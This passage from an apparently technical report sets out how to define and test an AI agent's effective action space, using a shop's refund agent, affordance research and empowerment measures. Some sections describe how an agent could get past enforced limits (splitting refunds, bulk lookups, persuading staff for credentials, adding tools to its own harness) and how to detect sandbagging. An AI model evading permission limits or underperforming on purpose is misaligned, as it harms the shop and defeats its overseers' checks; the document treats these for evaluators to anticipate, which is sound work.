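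This reply is convincing where someone can replace one part and keep the rest. The shop could use a different model with the same harness, so the line between them reflects a choice it has. The objection is stronger when the parts can't be used separately. If a developer had trained a model so closely around one harness that it failed in every other, the shop could only accept or reject the two together, and a separate score for the model would be useless to it.

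## Defining the effective action space

Once the shop has settled what counts as its agent, it can ask what that agent can do. A common answer is a list of tools, as in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which states that "Tools define an AI agent's action space". Stein was tracking 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents, and this definition suits that job because nobody could test every agent that might use them. Stein treats the model's skill at choosing the right steps separately, as "goal complexity". But a shop deciding what to delegate needs a definition that includes skill, because a tool for changing delivery addresses doesn't help customers much if the agent gets the address wrong four times in ten.

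### From a list of outcomes to a formula

The effective action space consists of outcomes, meaning states of the world that the agent can bring about. An evaluator can work it out in four steps:

1. List the outcomes of interest, both wanted and unwanted.
2. Keep those that some tool can produce.
3. Keep those that the permissions allow. Only permissions that software enforces count here, because an agent can ignore a written instruction.
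4. Keep those that the agent completes at or above a chosen rate.

In symbols,

E(c, s, t, θ) = {o ∈ O : o ∈ Tool(c), o ∈ Perm(c) and r(o; c, s, t) ≥ θ}

where:

- O is the list of outcomes of interest, and o is one of them.
- c is the configuration: the model, harness, tools, permissions and environment.
- s is the starting state, such as the contents of the order database.
- t is the time limit.
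- Tool(c) and Perm(c) are the outcomes that the tools can produce and that the enforced permissions allow.
- r is the completion rate, which the evaluator has to estimate by testing.
- θ is the lowest completion rate that counts.

Suppose the shop has added a tool for changing addresses, and the code that calls the payment service enforces the 100-dollar limit on refunds. The shop is interested in five outcomes.

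| Outcome | Tool | Permission | Completion rate | In the space at θ = 0.8 | In the space at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Yes | Yes | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| Refund up to 100 dollars | Yes | Yes | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Refund more than 100 dollars | Yes | No | – | No | No |
| Change a delivery address | Yes | Yes | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Export the customer table | No dedicated tool | – | – | No | No |

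Four outcomes have tools, and the permissions allow three of those. Two pass at a threshold of 0.8 and three at 0.5.

Strictly speaking, the second and third steps are redundant. If nothing in the configuration can produce an outcome, or something always blocks it, its completion rate is zero and the fourth step will exclude it. But the earlier steps reduce the testing needed and show why an outcome is missing. Changing one setting would make larger refunds possible, whereas address changes need a more skilful agent or a better tool.

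### Why the formula needs four conditions

The configuration is included because any of its parts can change the result. The starting state matters because it can make an action impossible for any agent. For example, nobody can redirect a parcel through the shop's system after the courier has collected it. Suppose the shop measured its rate of 0.60 on 100 tickets, and in 30 of them the parcel had already left. The agent therefore changed 60 of the 70 addresses that could still be changed. For unshipped orders, its rate is about 0.86, which passes even the higher threshold. An evaluator can use a mixture of starting states but should describe it.

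*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to include a time limit or other budget in the definition. It distinguishes everything that a system's information, tools and permissions could support from what the system achieves within a fixed budget of time, text or tool calls. An upgrade can expand what the system could do in principle and still worsen its results within the budget. In Liu's smallest example, the task is to say whether two random bits differ. The old system sees only one bit, always answers that they don't differ, and is right half the time. The new system sees both bits and could always be right, but within the same budget it can only apply the opposite of the correct rule, so it is always wrong. Liu proves that a new system does at least as well on every task at the same budget only if it can still match everything the old one could do at that budget, if necessary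 by mixing strategies. The example is artificial, but an agent with forty new tools and a ten-minute limit might well use up its time trying the wrong ones.

The threshold depends on what is at stake, so an evaluator can set different thresholds for desired and harmful outcomes. A shop might want 0.95 before it lets the agent issue refunds unsupervised. The threshold for a harmful outcome should be much lower, since an agent that exported the customer table in one attempt out of fifty would be a serious problem. The results of failed attempts also belong on the list as separate outcomes, such as "parcel sent to the wrong address" if some failed address changes send parcels to strangers.

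### Affordances filed by effect

Roboticists had earlier seen the advantage of starting from outcomes. Şahin and colleagues write an affordance, from the robot's point of view, as

(effect, (entity, behaviour))

where the entity is something the robot perceives and the behaviour is one of its routines. A robot that has lifted a black can and a blue can with its right hand can merge the two records into one about cans of any colour. If its left hand works as well, it can merge the hands too. Walking along a road and swimming across a river go under the same effect, "traversed". STRIPS, a classic planning system, instead files such knowledge by action, so walking and swimming are separate entries.

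In a preliminary experiment, a mobile robot faced 2,000 random arrangements of boxes, balls and cylinders. It tried movements from a set of seven, from a sharp right turn to a sharp left turn, and recorded whether it got through. A ball in its path didn't count as an obstacle if the robot could roll it aside. The robot then learned from these records which arrangements it could get through.

Grouping affordances by effect lets an evaluator list every route to a refund in one place. But the formalism does not record how often a behaviour succeeds. It assumes that the effect follows whenever the robot applies the behaviour, and it leaves exceptions, such as a ball glued to a table, to a separate system. It therefore has no way to represent an address change that succeeds 60 percent of the time, which is too unreliable to be a rule and fails too often for the failures to be exceptions.

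### Affordances with a threshold

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, supply the missing number. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program in a state s takes an action a and ends up in a new state with some probability. Each action has an intent, which is the distribution of next states that it should produce. A coffee machine affords making coffee because using it reliably results in coffee, even if the agent is about to go to bed and shouldn't drink any. The intent I_a is satisfied to degree ε in state s if

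d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

where P gives the actual probabilities of the next states. The distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. An affordance is then a set of state-action pairs that satisfy their intents to degree ε. In a grid with walls, for example, moving left is in the set for every square except those with a wall immediately to the left.

If the intent is a single state, ε turns out to be the threshold θ in another form. Suppose the action reaches the intended state with probability p. The two distributions differ by 1 − p at that state, and by another 1 − p across all the others, so half the sum is 1 − p. The condition becomes p ≥ 1 − ε, and an ε of 0.2 corresponds to a θ of 0.8. (The paper also remarks that any ε below the success probability gives the same affordance, which doesn't follow from the definition. With p = 0.9, an ε of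 0.2 admits the action but an ε of 0.05 excludes it.)

Whether this definition captures skill depends on what counts as an action. P describes what happens after the agent has acted. If the action is a well-formed call to the refund tool, P reflects only the reliability of the back office and doesn't fall when the model writes the wrong amount. If the action is "handle this refund", including all the model's intermediate steps, P also reflects the model's mistakes and is the completion rate in the shop's table.

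*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) uses actions of the second sort, such as picking up an orange block, and defines each intent over the whole course of the action. It also extends the definition to many tasks. An affordance is robust if, for a task drawn at random, the probability of missing the intent by ζ or more is at most δ. The extra threshold δ is useful because an average can hide a systematic failure. Suppose a tenth of the shop's refunds involve gift cards. One agent fails on all of these and succeeds on everything else, while another fails on a random tenth of every kind of refund. Both have a completion rate of 0.90, but with ζ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, only the second agent's refunds are robust.

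In the accompanying experiments, a language model proposed moves for a simulated robot arm that had to bring blocks together, and predicted the result of each move. With three blocks, a planner that considered every move didn't finish within its limit of ten steps. A planner restricted to the language model's proposed moves took five steps on average. With a correct list of possible moves, produced by a conventional program, the planner took two steps on average and needed about 16 calls to the language model instead of 43. These averages cover only four runs, but the gap between the proposed and the correct list suggests that asking an agent what it can do is a poor way to decide which outcomes pass, though it may be a good way to start the list O.

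### When two identical descriptions hide a difference

An evaluator usually knows a configuration only through a description, which may leave out something important. *Towards a Logic of Affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to represent such omissions. It defines an affordance as a relation among an actor, an object and an environment, each with a list of properties. Its main example is dunking a basketball, which requires a suitable player, ball and playground. In its table of ten players, two are listed as 181 centimetres tall with professional agility, yet only one can dunk. The other may have a knee injury, which the table doesn't record.

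Combinations with the same listed properties can differ in whether they can perform an action, so the relation is given two approximations. The lower approximation contains a combination only if every combination with the same listed properties can perform the action. The upper approximation contains it if at least one can. Some players who are 181 centimetres tall and have professional agility can dunk and others can't, so dunking by such a player is in the upper approximation but not the lower.

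Two shops could list the same model, harness and tools when only one has working payment credentials. Refunds are then in the upper approximation for that description but not the lower one. A cautious buyer should rely on the lower approximation, while someone assessing risks should use the upper. If the evaluator adds the state of the credentials to the description, the two shops have different descriptions and the approximations can agree.

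### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment assigns a number to an agent's options without needing a list of goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations:

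𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the later observation, and I is their mutual information, which is how much information, in bits, the actions provide about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions from state s. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach.

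In one example of empowerment, an agent in a maze can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of actions. But most of these end in the same places as others, and even without walls the agent could reach at most 61 squares, so its empowerment is at most just under six bits. Empowerment therefore doesn't distinguish between actions that have the same result.

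Empowerment also doesn't account for skill. It is a maximum over all the actions a controller could choose, so two models with the same tools have the same empowerment even if one constantly picks the wrong tool. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) replaces the maximum with the agent's actual behaviour and calls the result effective empowerment, which it estimates from records of what the agent did and saw. In small text games where effective empowerment could also be calculated directly, the estimates ranked situations in much the same order as the direct calculations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes, with only two squares to move between, scored very low. One that could push the boxes aside scored higher than one with a single open route.

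An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has zero effective empowerment, because its action adds no information about the future beyond what the state already provides. Even a refund agent that handled every ticket perfectly could score zero if it acted predictably and the ticket counted as part of the state. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents varied goals, so that they behaved differently from the same position. An evaluator applying the measure to a routine service would have to vary the requests in the same way.

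More bits of empowerment don't necessarily mean more useful options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals who depends on a robot. Under one arrangement, the person can flip one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. This gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals, and the person can't reach any of them. Under the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can reach whichever goal they choose, but this gives only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

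They compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that raises the probability of attaining each goal to a power ζ (unrelated to the ζ above), adds up the results and takes the logarithm. The sum could also replace the threshold for an AI agent. The shop's three permitted outcomes have rates of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.60, which add up to 2.48 when ζ is 1. When ζ is 2 they come to 2.13, because squaring lowers the rate for the unreliable address changes the most. Unlike the threshold, the sum doesn't ignore a rate of 0.79 while counting 0.81 in full. But a manager can't tell from 2.13 which outcomes the agent can handle, so the sum is better as a supplement to the table than as a replacement.

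### Counting calls or counting outcomes

The number of things an agent can do depends heavily on whether one counts tools, calls or outcomes. The refund tool is one tool, but it accepts 10,000 amounts, from one cent to 100 dollars, so it allows 10,000 different calls for each order. The shop listed all of these as a single outcome, "refund up to 100 dollars".

Neither tools nor calls correspond one-to-one with outcomes. Stein notes that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right access tokens. Removing one of these tools may therefore leave the outcome possible. The amount a single call does also varies. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, divides an agent's action space into text and actions on the environment, and allows one such action to stand for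 a sequence of smaller ones. "Process a return" could be one action or five, depending on how the developer wrote the tool.

Counting outcomes only partly solves the problem, because the evaluator must still decide when two outcomes are the same. Şahin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for their robot. Lifting a blue can makes a blue blob rise in its view and lifting a red can makes a red blob rise, and the robot must treat these as the same effect before it can learn anything general about lifting. Similarly, the empowerment formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. The refund tool gives about 13.3 bits of empowerment per order if the sensor records the exact refund amount, but one bit if it records only whether money went out.

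A practical rule is to separate two outcomes if someone would make a different decision about them. Refunds of 40 and 41 dollars can share a row in the shop's table, but a refund to the customer's card and one to a stranger's account need separate rows, even though the same tool might produce both. The evaluator, not the agent, should choose what to record, because an agent can change things it never observes. For example, if it overwrites an order and never looks at it again, its observations won't show the damage.

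### Tools that can do almost anything

A lookup tool has a narrow range of uses, but a code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, and nobody can list in advance everything such programs might do. Browsers and tools that control a whole computer are similarly open-ended, and they are also common. Stein estimates that tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27 percent of tool use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. General-purpose tools drove the increase.

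Giving the refund agent a code interpreter makes the second step of the definition almost useless, because some program could produce nearly every outcome on the list. If the interpreter can log in to the database with read access, a few lines of code can export the customer table. The third step then matters much more. An evaluator has to find out which networks, files and credentials the interpreter can use, since these now determine what is possible.

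Even with an interpreter, the list O can stay finite, because the shop only needs to know about certain outcomes, such as leaked customer data, money sent to the wrong person or deleted orders. Adding the interpreter changes which of these outcomes pass, but not the list itself. The result doesn't cover outcomes nobody thought to include, so an effective action space may be small only because the list is short.

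*Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) narrows the possibilities in another way for tools that operate a screen. A click can land on any point, so the number of possible clicks is enormous. The method has a model write code that analyzes the current screen, picks out the actions that suit a given intent, and returns a box around the relevant object. All the clicks inside the box then count as one option. This helps an agent that already has an intent, but an evaluator looking for unexpected uses would still need to supply the intents.

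### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The shop's table excludes refunds above 100 dollars because the code blocks any request for a larger amount. But if the code checks each request separately, the agent can refund 150 dollars as two payments of 75. If each payment succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, both succeed 81 percent of the time, which meets even the 0.8 threshold. A refund of 250 dollars needs three payments and succeeds about 73 percent of the time, so it meets only the 0.5 threshold.

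The customer table has a similar weakness. If order numbers run in sequence and each lookup returns a name and address, an agent can copy the details of 1,000 customers by looking up 1,000 orders. With a success rate of 0.98 per lookup, at least one lookup will almost certainly fail, but if the agent makes up to three attempts at each order and failures are independent, it gets the complete set about 99 percent of the time. At two seconds per lookup, this takes a little over half an hour, so the export is in the effective action space if the agent has an hour but not if it has only ten minutes.

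With these routes included and an hour allowed, four outcomes pass at 0.8 instead of two, although the agent has not changed. The table was wrong because it matched each outcome with a single call. Tool(c) should contain an outcome if some sequence of calls produces it, and Perm(c) should contain it if the software allows every call in such a sequence. To prevent large refunds, the shop has to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order.

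*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists chaining tools into longer workflows among the benefits of tool use, so an evaluator can't assume that such sequences are rare. Stein warns that some actions are harmful only in combination. Checking every combination is difficult because the refund agent's five tools allow nearly ten million sequences of ten calls, even before counting different order numbers and amounts. It is much easier for the evaluator to start with an outcome that the shop wants to prevent, such as a refund of more than 100 dollars, and look for ways the agent could produce it. Şahin and colleagues organize a robot's knowledge in the same order, starting with the outcome.

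### Actions that need further means

Some outcomes are possible only after the agent acquires something it lacks at the start, such as the employee approval required for refunds above 100 dollars. If the shop has built an approval step into the harness, the configuration already includes asking for approval as an ordinary route. The evaluator should then list "refund above 100 dollars with approval" and "refund above 100 dollars without approval" as two outcomes, because the shop wants only the first.

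Other acquisitions change the configuration itself. An agent might persuade an employee to share the payment credentials, or write a new tool and add it to its own harness. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) notes that a model can use a new tool once its description is added to the prompt. The harness still needs software to carry out the calls, but agents can write that too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 percent of the new tool servers (programs that make tools available to agents) published in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025.

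The formula refers to one configuration, c, so the clearest approach is to leave such outcomes out of E(c, s, t, θ) and report them separately, much as Apollo separates reachable capabilities from present ones. Their completion rate should cover the whole route. If the agent obtains the credentials in one attempt out of twenty and then completes 90 percent of large refunds, the rate for the route is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5 percent. That is far below either threshold in the shop's table, but few shops would accept it for unauthorised payments.

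## Testing which actions the agent can complete

An evaluator can learn much about an agent's effective action space by reading code and settings, but to measure its completion rates, they have to run the agent and count how often it succeeds. Psychologists have tested people in a similar way for decades, and evaluators of AI agents can borrow much of their method.

### Warren's staircase

Malo and Prié call Warren's 1984 staircase experiment a reference for measuring how people perceive affordances. As Lobo and colleagues describe it, Warren sorted participants into short and tall groups and asked them whether they could climb steps of various heights. A person's critical height was the step height they judged climbable half of the time. As expected, the tall group judged higher steps climbable. But when Warren divided each critical height by leg length, the groups no longer differed significantly.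 People in both groups judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 times their own leg length.

Warren also had a biomechanical model of why this should happen. It gives the critical height as

R_c = Leg + ULeg − LLeg

where Leg is the length of the whole leg, ULeg the length of the upper leg and LLeg the length of the lower leg. Dividing both sides by Leg gives

R_c / Leg = 1 + (ULeg − LLeg) / Leg

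The right-hand side contains only proportions. Tall and short adults have legs of different lengths but similar proportions, so the ratio should be the same for both. A person with a 75-centimetre leg should accept steps up to 66 centimetres, and a person with a 95-centimetre leg should accept steps up to about 84.

Warren looked for the optimal stair height by measuring the energy people used in climbing and by asking which stairs they preferred by sight. Both methods put it at about a quarter of leg length, or 19 and 24 centimetres for these two people.

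The ratio is useful because it predicts which steps a new person will judge climbable from body measurements alone. *The affordance of barrier crossing in young children* (Snapp-Childs and Bingham, 2009) reviews later studies that found limits to this. Children aged six to ten also chose a highest climbable step of 0.88 leg lengths, but older adults had a lower limit, which one group of researchers attributed to weaker legs and stiffer hips. For infants and toddlers, body measurements predicted very little, and experience of moving around was a better guide.

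Snapp-Childs and Bingham then tested 11 four-year-olds, 11 six-year-olds and 10 adults. Each participant crossed a gap, a foam obstacle and a step, all scaled to 20 to 25 percent of their own leg length. Relative to leg length, the four-year-olds lifted their toes higher over the barriers than the adults did, so leg length alone did not determine clearance. Their toe height also varied more from one crossing to the next. Across the ages, clearance was roughly 2.14 times this variability plus 0.09, with both measured in leg lengths. Someone whose toe height varied by 3 percent of leg length would therefore clear a barrier by about 15 percent. The formula is only a rough guide, because variability predicted clearance well for the gap but poorly for the foam obstacle, but it suggests that a person's reliability can matter as much as their size.

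### From a cut-off to a curve

A critical point divides steps into possible and impossible ones. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, object that researchers can't agree on where to put it. Some use the best performance they observe, such as the narrowest doorway a person gets through. Others use the point where people succeed on 50, 67 or 75 percent of trials. The best performance is an especially poor choice for comparing people, because an erratic person's best attempt is further from their usual one than a consistent person's.

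They propose measuring the probability of success at every level of difficulty and fitting a curve. For doorways, they use

p(x) = Φ((x − μ) / σ)

where x is the width of the doorway and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The value μ is the width at which a person succeeds half of the time, and σ describes how gradually success gives way to failure. If σ is tiny, the curve is nearly a vertical step and the old division into possible and impossible works well. Whether an affordance is all-or-nothing thus becomes something to find out by experiment.

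Franchak and Adolph illustrate this with two people who tried to walk through doorways without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman succeeded half of the time at 46.6 centimetres, and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2. The spread of her success curve was 0.7 centimetres, and his was 1.4. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they are given in centimetres, so they are probably standard deviations.) To succeed 95 percent of the time, she would need about 1.2 centimetres more than her 50 percent width, and he about 2.3 centimetres more than his. Reporting only the 50 percent widths would leave out this difference.

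The curve also separates what a person can do from what is worth trying, which depends on the penalty for failure. A 50 percent chance of success may be good enough if failing means getting stuck in a doorway, but not if it means falling off a ledge. Whoever reads the curve has to decide what chance is good enough, as the shop does when it chooses the threshold θ.

Changes in body and skill shift these curves. Franchak and Adolph followed a woman who squeezed sideways through doorways each week during pregnancy and again after giving birth. The width she needed grew with her torso and shrank after the birth, while the spread of the curve stayed the same. Her threshold was always smaller than her torso measured from back to navel because she compressed her body as she squeezed through, so that measurement alone would have underestimated her ability to fit.

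In combined data from six studies of 178 infants, aged 10 to 18 months, walking down slopes, the number of days since an infant had started walking accounted for 60 percent of the variation in the steepness they could manage, while age accounted for only 41 percent. More experienced walkers managed steeper slopes, but their success rates fell no more sharply as steepness increased, so an extra eight degrees was as hard for an experienced walker as for a beginner. These comparisons were mostly between different infants, so they are weaker evidence about how a single infant improves.

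### A difficulty curve for the refund agent

To apply the method to an AI agent, the evaluator needs something that makes the task harder by degrees. Suppose customers of the shop often return several items at once, bought with different discounts but worth less than 100 dollars together. Each extra item means another lookup and more arithmetic, so the number of items is a reasonable measure of difficulty. The evaluator writes 50 different tickets at each of five levels, runs each ticket once, and checks the payment records for exactly the right refund. The results might look like this:

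| Items returned | Correct refunds out of 50 | Completion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 98% | 90–100% |
| 2 | 47 | 94% | 84–98% |
| 4 | 42 | 84% | 71–92% |
| 8 | 27 | 54% | 40–67% |
| 16 | 9 | 18% | 10–31% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count. A smooth curve through the five points drops below 80 percent at about four items and below 50 percent at a little over eight.

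With a threshold of 80 percent, four-item returns pass if the shop goes by the measured rate. They fail if it requires the whole interval to be above 80 percent, because the true rate could be as low as 71 percent. Either rule is defensible, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever rule lets the agent pass. Publishing the whole table lets a more cautious shop apply its own threshold without repeating the test.

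Establishing a high success rate takes many trials. Even 50 correct refunds out of 50 would give an interval that starts at 93 percent, and showing a rate of at least 95 percent would take 73 successes in a row. The same arithmetic applies to harmful outcomes. If 50 attempts to make the agent export the customer table all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 7 percent. The tester would need 381 attempts without an export to bring the upper end of the interval below 1 percent.

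Franchak and Adolph point out that two trials at one difficulty level can only produce a success rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, and that widely spaced levels can miss the range where the success rate falls. They recommend finding that range quickly and concentrating the trials there. The shop could run ten tickets at each level, see that performance drops between four and sixteen items, and use the rest of its trials on returns of five, six, ten and twelve items.

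The evaluator should also run some tickets several times. A success rate of 54 percent on tickets with eight items could mean that the agent has roughly an even chance on every ticket, or that it always handles about half of them and never handles the rest. In the second case, retrying a failed ticket is pointless, and something other than the number of items is making tickets hard. Repeated runs of the same ticket aren't independent evidence. The shop learns much less about its customers from 50 runs spread over five tickets than from single runs of 50 tickets, so an interval that treats each run as a separate ticket would be too narrow.

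The experiments with the simulated robot arm suggested that asking the agent which returns it can handle can't replace counting the ones it completes. People aren't entirely reliable judges of their own limits either. In a study that Franchak and Adolph cite, participants' reports of whether they could catch fly balls matched their best performance rather than what they managed half of the time.

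### Whether a model has anything like leg length

If a model had a property that worked like leg length, an evaluator could measure it once and predict the completion rate for any return without running more tickets. That is a demanding standard. Leg length can be measured without asking anyone to climb, it has the same unit as step height, and dividing step height by it makes different people's results coincide.

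The closest candidate is probably the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. A customer's correspondence and a context window are both measured in tokens, so one can divide the length of the first by that of the second. If the ratio is above one, the correspondence doesn't fit, and the agent will miss part of it unless the harness shortens it or supplies it in pieces. Below one, the ratio is a poor predictor of whether the model will find the relevant sentence and act on it, since two models with equal windows can differ greatly in that ability.

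Shoulder width has a milder form of the same problem. Warren and a colleague found that people turn their shoulders when a doorway is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Franchak and Adolph explain that people sway as they walk, so the space they need depends on their movement as well as their dimensions. A static measurement sets a limit but doesn't show how well someone operates within it.

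Parameter count and training computation can also be measured without running any tickets, but neither shares a unit with a refund. Developers can also train two models of the same size on quite different material. A general benchmark score may predict better, but it measures performance, so using it is more like predicting whether someone can climb a step from how well they climb ladders. This can work, and a shop comparing ten models could reasonably use benchmark scores to choose three to test. But the scores don't explain why those models succeed, and they may fail to predict performance on a task unlike those in the benchmark.

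The infants on slopes may be a better comparison than Warren's adults. Practice best predicted the infants' limits, and a model's training on particular tools is roughly a kind of practice. But that training is harder to measure than an infant's days of walking, because many developers don't publish what they trained their models on.

For human studies, Franchak and Adolph advise measuring in ordinary units first, such as centimetres or degrees, because choosing a body-scaled unit in advance assumes that ability scales with that body dimension. The same order makes sense for agents. An evaluator can plot several models' completion rates against the number of items, then check whether dividing that number by some property of each model makes the curves overlap. Until the evaluator finds a property that does this for the task, each model should have a separate curve.

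### What a list of tools leaves out

Listing tools takes much less work than testing them, and can be done on a scale that testing can't match. The largest survey of this kind is Stein's, which covers tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred, and used a language model to exclude entries that weren't servers. The remaining 19,388 servers offer the 177,436 tools in the survey.

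The language model then sorted the tools by what they do. About 51 percent only read data, 13 percent analyse it, and 36 percent are action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's classification 81 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the tools are for software development and other IT work. The number of servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

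To estimate use, Stein counted downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. The reported rise in the use of action tools is therefore a rise in their share of downloads. A download means that someone installed a server, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server had nine tools for editing files and one for reading them, and its users only read files, the estimate would attribute nine-tenths of its use to editing.

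These figures don't measure how well agents use the tools, so they can overstate agents' abilities. An agent might pay the right person every time through one of the 1,578 payment servers and half of the time through another. The survey relied on published descriptions, so it could also include tools that no longer work. It omits the private tools that companies build for themselves, which is why Stein treats the total as a lower bound on the actions available to agents.

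A list of published tools is still useful for deciding what to test. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A regulator who saw a growing number of payment servers would have good reason to test how agents handle payments. Stein expects this kind of monitoring to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because a list can't show what an agent does with a web browser.

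### When a test gives the wrong rate

Even a careful count can be misleading, and the shape of the curve is often the first sign. Franchak and Adolph note that the curve will be flat if success doesn't depend on the variable a researcher has chosen, and that beginning walkers may fall even on level ground, so their curve never reaches 100 percent. If the refund agent completes only 60 percent of returns whether they contain one item or eight, the number of items probably isn't causing its failures.

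One possible cause is weak elicitation, which means the test doesn't draw out what the model can do, through means such as better prompts, clearer tool descriptions or more time. In that case, the completion rate rises sharply after a change that doesn't make the task itself easier, such as adding an example of a well-formed request. The failures also tend to be similar. If most failed refunds have the right amount in the wrong format, the model can evidently do the arithmetic.

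An evaluator can check for this by improving the setup in rounds and reporting the gain from each round. If the last round raised the rate for eight-item returns from 54 to 70 percent, another round might raise it further. If the last two rounds brought no gain, the estimate is more trustworthy, although a better prompt may still exist. The final score should come from tickets that weren't used to improve the setup. Otherwise the prompt may be fitted to the tickets it is scored on, and the rate will be too high.

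A company that only wants to know how its agent will perform next week can skip these rounds and test its own prompt without fixing any faults in it.

A different error is to count refusals as failures. If the agent declines requests from customers who sound threatening, its completion rate falls, but it may still have been able to issue the refunds. Infants and adults also refuse more often at ledges than at doorways, because falling is worse than getting stuck, so counting their refusals as failures would underestimate what they can do at ledges.

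Refusals usually depend more on the wording or subject of a request than on its difficulty. The evaluator can reword the angry messages politely, keep the facts the same, and see whether the agent then issues the refunds. The evaluator can also record each run as completed, attempted without success, or not attempted, much as Harding and Sharadin separate the rates of trying and succeeding. The difference between failing and not attempting matters most for harmful outcomes, because a clever prompt might get past a refusal. An agent that tries to export the customer table and can't find a way is safer than one that refuses, at least until someone gives it a new tool.

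Some refusals are harder to spot because the log contains ordinary-looking mistakes. A model might make a half-hearted attempt, or do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. One warning sign is that the agent fails a task but completes harder ones requiring the same steps. Another is a large improvement after a little extra training, which is unlikely to have taught the model the whole skill.

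A tool the evaluator hasn't noticed can make the completion rate too high. For example, the person who wrote the test tickets might have left a spreadsheet of correct refunds in a folder the agent can read. The agent might then complete 98 percent of sixteen-item returns, and its curve would stay high when it should fall. The evaluator should check the log for calls that the task didn't require. A more thorough check is to remove the tool the agent is supposed to use and run the test again. If refunds continue without the refund tool, the agent has another route to the payment service.

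The test environment may also be easier than the real one. For example, test customers give their order numbers, the database has no duplicate entries, and the simulated payment service never times out. The evaluator can see that the test was too easy when the agent's completion rate with real customers falls below the interval from the test. To find this out earlier, the evaluator can build tickets from old customer messages, with names removed, and make the simulated services fail about as often as the real ones.

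A drop after launch can also come from a harder mix of tickets rather than a test environment that was too easy. Suppose the shop had tested only one-item and two-item returns, in equal numbers, and reported a completion rate of 96 percent. If 40 percent of real returns have one item, and returns of two, four and eight items make up 20 percent each, the rates in the table imply an overall rate of about 86 percent. The shop can tell the two explanations apart by comparing the test and live rates at each number of items. If they match, it should change the mix of tickets in its next test. If the agent does worse even on one-item returns, it should look for what the simulation left out.

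## Dividing a result between model, harness and their fit

A completion rate measures the whole configuration of model and harness. If the refund agent gets 84 percent of four-item returns right, the shop can't tell from that figure whether a better model or a better harness would raise it more.

Published scores seldom help to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because each model's score usually comes from a single harness, which the developer may not describe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. In figures from March 2026, the six leading models were within 4.9 percentage points of each other when they used the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with that harness but 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Comparing its Claude Code score with other models' standard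 scores would have greatly overstated its lead.

### Running every model under every harness

Statisticians separate two causes with a factorial experiment. Here, that means running every model under every harness, several times each, on the same tasks and with the same limits. Wang and colleagues write the score from one run as

y_mhk = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhk

where:

- y_mhk is the average score of model m under harness h in run k.
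- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α_m is the model effect, or how far m's average across all the harnesses is from μ.
- β_h is the harness effect, or how far h's average across all the models is from μ.
- γ_mh is the interaction, or how far the average for this pair is from μ + α_m + β_h. It is positive if m and h do better together than their separate averages suggest.
- ε_mhk is how far this run is from the pair's own average.

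If every pair has the same number of runs, squaring each effect and adding up the squares over all the runs splits the total variation exactly:

SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_run

Dividing each term by the total gives four shares. Detecting an interaction requires at least two models and two harnesses, with each model-harness pair run at least twice, because one run isn't enough to tell a good fit from luck.

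### Three similar models and three very different harnesses

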